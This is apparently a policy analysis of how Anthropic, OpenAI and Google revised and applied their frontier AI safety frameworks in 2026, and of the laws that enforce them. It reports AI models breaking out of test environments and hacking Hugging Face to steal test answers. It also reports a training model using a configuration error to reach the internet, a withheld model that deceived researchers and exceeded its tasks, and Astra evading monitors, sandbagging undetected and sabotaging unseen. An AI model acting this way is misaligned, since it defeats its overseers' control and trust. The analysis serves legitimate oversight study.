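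Suppose AI abilities used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale. Once the easy discoveries run out, progress would fall to 5 points a year without AI's help, but AI research tools keep it at 10. This meets the speed requirement in version 3.1 because it is double the rate without AI. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 20 points a year, double the earlier rate. Anthropic explains that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace may just continue. This reason is coherent, but the revision makes it harder to reach the threshold that activates most of the remaining promises to delay. Anthropic also changed the requirement that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, so that the trend must now be one that "seems likely" to.

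The new threshold for novel weapons also covers less destructive weapons, but it requires a more capable model. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help expert teams make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. Version 3.4 covers weapons with effects comparable to Covid-19 or worse, but the model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model that only helped an expert team work faster might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

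The texts also contain changes that the summaries leave out or underplay. Version 3.0 required feedback on each Risk Report from "separate internal reviewers", and version 3.1 dropped the word "separate". Version 3.0 also required reports to cover an internal model if it posed significantly more risk than Anthropic's public ones. Version 3.1 changed the comparison to any model that an earlier report covered, so if one report describes a dangerous internal model, the next can leave out an equally dangerous successor.

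The new comparison can also bring models into scope, for instance when Anthropic has released a risky public model since its last report. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of version 3.1, so a careful reader could find the change. But Anthropic's list of changes doesn't mention the new scope, though the policy requires it to record differences between versions.

### Delivery of the reports and goals

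Anthropic published its first Risk Report on 24 February 2026, together with version 3.0 of its policy. Under the policy, the next report was due between late May and late August. Anthropic's update log listed no second report as of 26 May, almost three months before the deadline.

On 2 April, five weeks after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of the Roadmap's goals. It had launched a set of ambitious research projects on security and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects. Anthropic didn't compare either achievement with a deadline in the announcement.

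Both goals were first steps that Anthropic could meet by starting projects and writing a report, whether or not the weights became harder to steal. Other goals in the first Roadmap are harder to satisfy that way. One is to develop a method of attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its paid programme for reporting them. Comparing the number of weaknesses each side found would show whether Anthropic had met this goal.

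## Disputes over wording at OpenAI and Google in February 2026

In February 2026, the month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI and Google each released a model that critics said needed more safeguards or tests under the company's own framework. Neither company had amended its framework before the release, and each defended the release by explaining how the existing text applied.

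### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

The dispute at OpenAI concerned the wording of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the 2023 beta version in April 2025. The new version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational role. Before deployment, a model with "High" capability now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

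OpenAI also stopped rerunning its capability tests on models with safeguards in place, and called such reruns a flawed approach. Instead, staff write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both.

OpenAI also changed the list of risks. It made AI self-improvement a category of its own, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It removed persuasion, which it said it would handle through other policies, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons into a new group called "Research Categories". The group also included long-range autonomy, which is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI promised to develop tests for the risks in this group but set no thresholds. The old framework had covered long-range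 autonomy under "model autonomy", one of the four risks that could hold up a release.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the rewrite followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

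### The clause about rivals' releases

The rewrite also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under the framework itself, OpenAI would also share information to support the claim that its safeguards were more protective.

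This is stricter than Anthropic's current policy in one respect, because OpenAI's requirements don't change if it can't establish what a rival has done. But the minimum level of protection depends on the least careful rival. If another company released a model with no filters against cyberattacks, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because dangerous help adds less risk when people can already get it elsewhere.

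The framework also has a less conspicuous provision of this kind. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much weight it gave this factor, so outsiders who look only for a public adjustment could miss its effect.

### Two readings of the same table

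In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model for long tasks. OpenAI announced in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity. The company wasn't certain that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed all three tests that OpenAI used as warning signs. OpenAI did not invoke the clause about rivals for this release, and the dispute concerned a different requirement.

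A table in OpenAI's framework lists the requirements for High cyber capability. One entry calls for safeguards "against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to stop a model that OpenAI's staff use heavily from, for example, sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. The entry doesn't mention autonomy, but the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, says that a model that could get past OpenAI's controls might undermine the company's other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

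Critics read the safeguards entry as written, and under that reading High cyber capability alone was enough to trigger it. OpenAI read the two columns together.

| | High cyber capability is enough | Long-range autonomy is also necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the requirement cover GPT-5.3-Codex? | Yes | Only if the model had long-range autonomy |
| What if the model clearly lacks autonomy? | OpenAI can use that evidence to meet the requirement | There is no requirement to meet |
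| What if the tests are inconclusive? | OpenAI needs other safeguards | Disputed |

An appendix to the framework supports the critics. It lists claims OpenAI could make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". This option would have little point if the requirement covered only models with autonomy.

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the requirement better. In that row of the table, the only danger from a misaligned model depends on autonomy, and the safeguards column is titled "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". A company has no reason to guard against behaviour its model is incapable of, but this argument depends on good evidence that the model is incapable of it.

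### The complaint and OpenAI's defence

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken a new California law, which holds large developers to their published frameworks, by releasing the model without the required safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied.

OpenAI had already defended itself in a note in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High cyber model needed these safeguards for internal use. Its "intended meaning" was that they were necessary only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this explicit in future versions. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that this conclusion rested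 on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

The system card also contains two admissions that weaken the defence. OpenAI had monitored its staff's Codex models for five months, but not in real time, and it conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way an adequate Safeguards Report on internal risks would require. It also admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no established cut-off. One of its proxies was TerminalBench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. The new model scored 77.3 percent and its predecessor 64 percent, but OpenAI didn't say what score would count as long-range autonomy.

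Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that the text was unambiguous and that OpenAI had violated it. He also argued that OpenAI was in breach even on its own reading. The company had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, a decision he praised. It could not rule out long-range autonomy either, but proceeded as though the model lacked it. OpenAI could answer that autonomy was only a Research Category, for which it had never set a threshold, but its reading would then make a safeguard depend on a capability it had no agreed way to detect.

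Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also concluded that the wording was clear. Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, the complainant, so the article gives its side of the dispute. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

Outside tests partly support OpenAI on the facts. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the company's simulated attacks from start to finish. The model lost track of its reasoning between stages and failed to adapt when its assumptions proved wrong. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. A model can work for that long and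 still be unable to carry out an attack without direction, so OpenAI's belief that the model lacked the relevant autonomy was defensible. But relying on that belief was a weaker standard than the one OpenAI had applied to cyber capability.

The High classification did lead OpenAI to use other safeguards. It ran automated monitors over cyber-related requests, required some users to verify their identity, and hired testers who spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the monitors. These measures also inconvenienced legitimate customers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 37 percent of the user prompts that the monitor flagged belonged to the restricted categories. OpenAI accepted these burdens based on uncertain results, much as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The disputed safeguards covered OpenAI's internal use, so customers would not have noticed them.

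### What happened after the complaint

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI kept to its interpretation in later releases. In March, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* again relied on a lack of evidence for long-range autonomy, citing TerminalBench and the limited ability of similar models to stay coherent and pursue a goal during internal use. The April system card for *GPT-5.5* took the same position more briefly, without the note about ambiguous wording. It also reported that the model seemed slightly more misaligned than its predecessor in most categories, though OpenAI found no evidence of severe misalignment.

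On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the company's framework under the California law. It describes High cyber capability in almost the same words as before, but it has no equivalent of the disputed entry and doesn't require particular safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches that level. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures to reduce risks to an acceptable level. The *Preparedness Framework* remains in use, and OpenAI calls it the foundation of its approach, but a future complaint like the Midas Project's would have much less basis in the document OpenAI has designated under the California law.

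In July, OpenAI encountered the kind of internal risk that the disputed safeguards were supposed to address. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited use inside the company, behaved in unwanted ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and improved its protections, so its practice changed regardless of what its framework required.

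That same month, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

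These models' behaviour shows the danger of waiting for evidence of autonomy before adding safeguards, because a company that can't measure autonomy well may get that evidence from an incident. It doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, since these models were later and more capable. In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

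### Which explanation fits OpenAI

Careless drafting left room for argument. OpenAI put a condition in the column about risks that it says it also meant to apply to the column about safeguards. In the appendix on misalignment, the definition of value alignment appears twice, once by mistake in the entry on autonomy. But careless drafting doesn't explain why OpenAI chose the interpretation that favoured releasing the model, or why it announced that interpretation on the day of the release.

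The critics' reading fits the wording better, mainly because of the appendix, though OpenAI's is a reasonable account of the clause's purpose. If this was an evasion, it reversed the method of McBarnet's firms, because OpenAI appealed to the purpose of a rule to narrow its wording. People who broke lockdown rules made similar appeals in the study by Meers and colleagues.

OpenAI could interpret the clause by announcing its "intended meaning" in a system card, which was also easier than amending the clause or using the exception for rivals. An amendment would have gone to the Safety Advisory Group for a recommendation, and the exception would have required evidence about another company.

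OpenAI's internal records could show whether that was the original meaning. Drafts and comments from early 2025 would be the most direct evidence, but plans from the following months might be more revealing, because people prepare for the rules they think they have. If the safety team had a deadline to finish these safeguards before the first High cyber model, regardless of its autonomy, then OpenAI adopted the narrower reading later. If the team had always planned to wait for signs of autonomy, the company's account would be much more credible.

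The records should also show when someone first noticed the problem and what OpenAI's leaders considered doing about it. If an email proposed the narrower reading because the safeguards would not be ready in time, that would be strong evidence of creative compliance. The framework requires OpenAI to document the reports the Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning, so an investigator could check whether the group decided what would count as long-range autonomy before it saw the results.

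### Google's update to Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Google launched an updated version of Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Mowshowitz complained that Google had released it with "zero safety discussions whatsoever".

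Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* promises new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing tests of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a report similar to a system card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that the public had used it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

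Google's first reply, even if accurate, doesn't settle the matter, because the promise covers updates to existing models, which could also require new tests. A better argument would have been that the increase was not "material" for the dangers the framework covers. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles, and a model can become much better at them without becoming better at making weapons. Gallagher also compares Deep Think with the standard model rather than the previous version of Deep Think, which may exaggerate the effect of the update. Still, such a large gain in reasoning is a good reason to check for dangerous abilities, since the puzzle score doesn't measure them.

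The second reply, if true, may mean that Google kept its promise, because the framework's wording, as Gallagher quotes it, concerns running tests, while the Midas Project had asked about publishing them. But "safety evaluations" is a broad term. It could refer to routine checks that the model refuses offensive requests, and only tests of whether the model helps with weapons and cyberattacks would answer the complaint.

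If Gallagher is right about the underlying model, the first reply would be a clear example of what creative compliance predicts, a company describing a new model as an update to an old one. Gallagher's inference is plausible but rests mainly on the timing of the two releases. Google also gained little if it published the new model's results only a week later. Mismatched schedules for Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro would explain that delay at least as well as a plan to avoid testing.

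A few dated records would nearly settle the case. Google knows which model weights Deep Think used on 12 February and when it tested those weights for dangerous capabilities. If it finished the tests before the launch, it was late only in publishing the results, and the spokesperson's first answer was incomplete or wrong. If it tested the weights between the two releases, users had a new model before Google knew whether the model had crossed a threshold. If Deep Think did run on Gemini 3 Pro, the useful record would be the assessment, if anyone made one, in which staff decided that the performance increase was not material.

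More precise wording would not prevent every dispute of this kind. Gallagher reports that a week after xAI adopted its 50 percent limit for dishonesty on the MASK test, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

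## OpenAI's Astra model and the pauses of August to October 2026

Six months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had to apply a much stricter part of the same framework. In August 2026 its staff found that Astra, a model they were preparing for release, might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks without human help. The framework calls for halting development at that level. OpenAI stopped some of its training, delayed parts of the release and later withheld Astra's planned successor. This is the strongest known case of a framework holding a company back.

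### The rule for a Critical model

Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, with tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework required safeguards during development even if OpenAI never planned to release the model, or had only forecast that it would become Critical.

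The halt could be short because OpenAI could end it by specifying a standard that nobody outside the company had to approve. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. An update would have been the natural time to add some, and in April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still using the April 2025 text when it tested Astra.

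### From the finding to the release

OpenAI's first stoppage of the summer came after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved in the attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers for work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each project before letting it resume.

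OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it scores.

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached a Critical level of ability. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened its controls on network access and model weights, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new controls.

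OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra projects had yet to be moved to more secure systems. Staff moved safety research first. The large run restarted on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the finding. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

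### The September pause and the withheld successor

On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reported that monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the mechanism for stopping the run had failed.

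OpenAI dates the resulting pause from 20 September to 1 October, but at first the company stopped only the affected run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places that decision hours after another disclosure on 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted about six days. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the resumption on 24 October.

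OpenAI kept releasing models it had already trained. It launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the same week as the decision to pause, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

However, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its next top model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation in its headline. According to press reports summarised by Gangwar, the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

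### The staged review of November

On 18 November OpenAI described a new process with three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the model.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without a live internet connection and has teams of its own models try to break out. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay, which comes from stored permission checks. This shutdown mechanism is a direct response to the September failure, and an outsider with access could time how long it takes.

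Employees then use the model outside that isolated environment, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, and afterwards it monitors all of the model's activity. In February, OpenAI had argued that its framework did not require safeguards against misalignment for the internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex. By November, it was applying such safeguards to frontier models without asking whether they had long-range autonomy, although it had not amended the clause in its framework.

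### What the safeguards and pauses cost

OpenAI estimated on 18 August that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. The increase in OpenAI's total computing is smaller, because the estimate leaves out the rest of training and any use that the company doesn't monitor. If monitored inference had been half of the total, for example, the total would rise by 10 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for the extra computing.

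OpenAI also said that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either. It warned that Astra's monitors would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work too, including long tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user might have to review the action before the model continued, while a task running through a developer's own software would stop.

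In a 30 November post, OpenAI said that pausing training and evaluation had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It therefore argued that all developers should adopt the same thresholds, but it did not specify the first one.

OpenAI itself reported nearly all of these costs, and it had reason to emphasise them. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill that August, and a company in that position gains from looking careful. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping". Still, withholding the model is hard to dismiss as an effort to look careful, because OpenAI had planned to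 sell it within weeks.

OpenAI also probably lost only weeks. In November it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical in cybersecurity. It had a commercial reason to wait, since customers would not want an agent that ignored instructions and deceived them.

### What the rule required and what OpenAI stopped

Read literally, the rule required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra by 7 August unless it had already specified a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls, and some training and evaluation of Astra continued.

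In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. OpenAI could argue that the halt did not yet apply to Astra, because it had only failed to rule out the Critical level and did not confirm it until 1 September. But it would be odd to require firmer proof before acting on a more dangerous level of ability.

A better defence is that the controls OpenAI announced on 7 August were the missing standard. The clause requires the company only to specify a standard, so the halt could have ended the day it began. This reading fits the wording, but it also means the clause imposes little by itself, because a company with a standard ready could satisfy it without losing a day of work.

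The requirement for safeguards during development had more effect, because OpenAI couldn't meet it with paperwork alone. Engineers had to move each Astra project to isolated systems and set up the monitoring before the project could resume. This requirement is the part of the framework that best matches the work OpenAI stopped in August.

The September pause matches the framework's text less closely. Under the framework, OpenAI should check any evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected and review whether its safeguards are sufficient, but the text doesn't mention a pause in that case. However, if the models in training were Critical, OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards to keep developing them, and it had just learned that one of its main safeguards had a gap. Either the framework required the pause indirectly, or OpenAI did more than the framework required.

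OpenAI also left the Critical rule in place for sixteen months while its models approached the threshold. If it had wanted to avoid a halt, it could have softened the rule in the update it had already said was coming. This is evidence against the prediction that companies soften clauses shortly before they would bind, and it contrasts with when Anthropic removed its automated-research threshold, in February.

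### The framework and the Hugging Face incident

The finding about Astra came about a month after the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell which changed OpenAI's behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported the company's statement that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also described the framework as having committed OpenAI to pausing once a model reached the Critical threshold, so a reader could easily conclude that the finding caused the two-week pause.

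The dates make this unlikely. OpenAI gave no start date, but on 18 August it described the pause in the past tense. A two-week pause that had ended by then must have started by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also places the pause after the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference earlier that week that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security.

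Staff may already have suspected that Astra was near the threshold, and on 18 August OpenAI cited both developments, along with rapid progress in its research. But the summer's best-known pause was probably not an application of the Critical rule.

The finding had a clearer effect on how OpenAI treated Astra afterwards. For all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI required the new monitoring during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. After the finding, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It also cited the finding as its reason for applying the strictest security to Astra. Comparing OpenAI's two monitoring requirements gives better evidence of the finding's effect than the pause does, because the attack on Hugging Face led to the general requirement, while the additional one applied only to the model that OpenAI thought might be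 Critical.

| What OpenAI stopped or added | When | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research work that could run code or reach the internet | July | Hugging Face incident |
| Stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks | Started by 4 August | Hugging Face incident, perhaps with concern about coming models |
| Paused Astra projects that fell short of the new controls | From 7 August | The finding about Astra |
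| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | From 7 August | The finding about Astra |
| Held back its largest run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Both |
| Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | The failure of 20 September |
| Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | The model's behaviour in tests |

Even the two measures that followed from the finding might have happened without a framework. OpenAI had learned that Astra could break into a well-protected browser and operating system, only weeks after other models had attacked a real company, and managers with no written policy might well have tightened security in response. In July, OpenAI had paused internal use of a model trained for long tasks because of the model's behavior, although it had not found the model to be Critical.

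Anthropic's conduct also suggests that companies restrict cyber-capable models for reasons other than their frameworks. Its framework stopped covering cyberattacks in February 2026. Yet in June, Axios reports, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, and an executive called the release "deliberately more conservative".

The framework probably affected the timing and form of OpenAI's response more than the decision to respond. It gave staff a threshold to test for and a name for the result, and it required safeguards before anyone had misused Astra. OpenAI announced the finding within a day, although the framework commits it to publishing results only for major deployments. Without a Critical category, OpenAI might have tightened its controls and said nothing until the release.

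### Whether 27 days was enough

OpenAI could move quickly because it had done much of the work before 7 August. It had released its first model with High cyber safeguards in February and strengthened them at each later launch. It had also spent about a month rebuilding its research systems after the attack on Hugging Face. The 27 days from the finding to the release therefore understate how long the work took.

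Some test results also support the claim that the safeguards had improved. When OpenAI tested ways to get around the models' restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, researchers gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of trials and Astra in none. Both tests left out some of the protections OpenAI uses in its products, so they measure the models more than the complete set of safeguards.

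But OpenAI had not published a pass mark for any of these results before it saw them. If Astra had refused only 80 percent of the requests, the company could still have called that a large improvement over 59 percent and released the model. The framework's standard is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, *Path to Astra*, so outsiders had no time to examine the standard between the two decisions.

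OpenAI's findings about monitoring are the best reason to suspect that the standard was flexible. The *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and Astra had more control over that reasoning than its predecessor did. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that the company's internal monitors missed.

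For a High or Critical model that can undermine its safeguards, the framework suggests that OpenAI require a case for the safeguards that holds up despite that ability. OpenAI replied that it had seen the evasion mainly when it told the model to evade, and that Astra broke security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's other tests. This evidence is relevant, but test results are less reliable when a model can hide its abilities. A company with a stricter standard might have waited until it could check the model without depending on reading its reasoning.

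OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August because it thought its new security requirements were good enough. On 20 September, a model in a training environment got past the company's network restrictions. Because this happened in training, it doesn't show that the released version of Astra was unsafe. The new requirements were a real improvement over July, since monitors caught the model within minutes, but they were weaker than OpenAI had believed when it ended the August hold.

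The evidence suggests that OpenAI built real safeguards quickly and then judged them by a standard loose enough to allow release on roughly the schedule it wanted. Its internal launch plans from July would help test the second claim. If they gave a date in August, the framework and the incident together delayed the release by some weeks. If they already gave early September, the safeguards may have taken money and staff time without delaying the release.

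### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August

On 18 August, eleven days after announcing the finding about Astra, OpenAI said it would change the framework. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and covers training as well as deployment. eWeek reported this as an admission that the framework was out of date.

OpenAI announced the change after applying the existing rule, and the practices it said it wanted to include were stricter than the existing text. Both facts weigh against the potential criticism that the company changed its rules as soon as they became a burden. Whatever the motive, the framework needed revision because it had no standard for Critical safeguards and OpenAI was now selling a Critical model. The more serious criticism is that OpenAI should have written that standard earlier, when it would not have known which version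 would let it release Astra.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, it described the three stages in a separate publication, *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI was still rating its new models as High or Critical that month, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

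OpenAI's practice therefore changed before its framework did, the reverse of what critics of these documents expect. But the *Preparedness Framework* does not yet require the monitoring of all internal tool use, the ban on live internet access during training or the review before each stage. OpenAI could drop any of these measures without amending the framework, and a grader comparing successive versions would find no weakened commitment.

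## Company frameworks as the basis for law

Until the end of 2025, an AI company that broke its own framework risked little beyond bad press. On 1 January 2026, a California law took effect that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, or face fines. How a company words its framework can therefore now determine what officials can punish. The European Union has been able to enforce similar rules since August 2026, and New York's take effect in January 2027.

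### What the laws require

California's SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and then convened a working group to propose another approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025). He signed SB 53 a year after the veto. Its main requirements, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), are that developers publish a framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

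The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk, works with outside parties and protects its model weights, among other topics. The law specifies the topics but leaves most of the content to the company. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), written for staff at AI companies, explains that the developer must then comply with its own framework. This duty applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

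New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties, and its voluntary Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed at least the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show the European Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

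| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Who decides what the framework promises | The company, on topics the law lists | The company, in more detail | The company, above some minimum requirements |
| Who judges it | Attorney General and courts | Attorney General and courts | European Commission |
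| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU's maximum fine, set by Article 101 of the AI Act, is far larger than the American ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million.

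The Code also limits what a company can leave out. A signatory chooses which attackers it will protect its weights from, but the list must include insiders, criminals and other outsiders who don't work for a state, and models that try to copy themselves out. In May 2025, Anthropic had excluded its best-placed employees from the attackers its security standard covers. Under the Code, a signatory can probably still decide how capable an insider to plan for.

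### Why a binding promise invites a vaguer one

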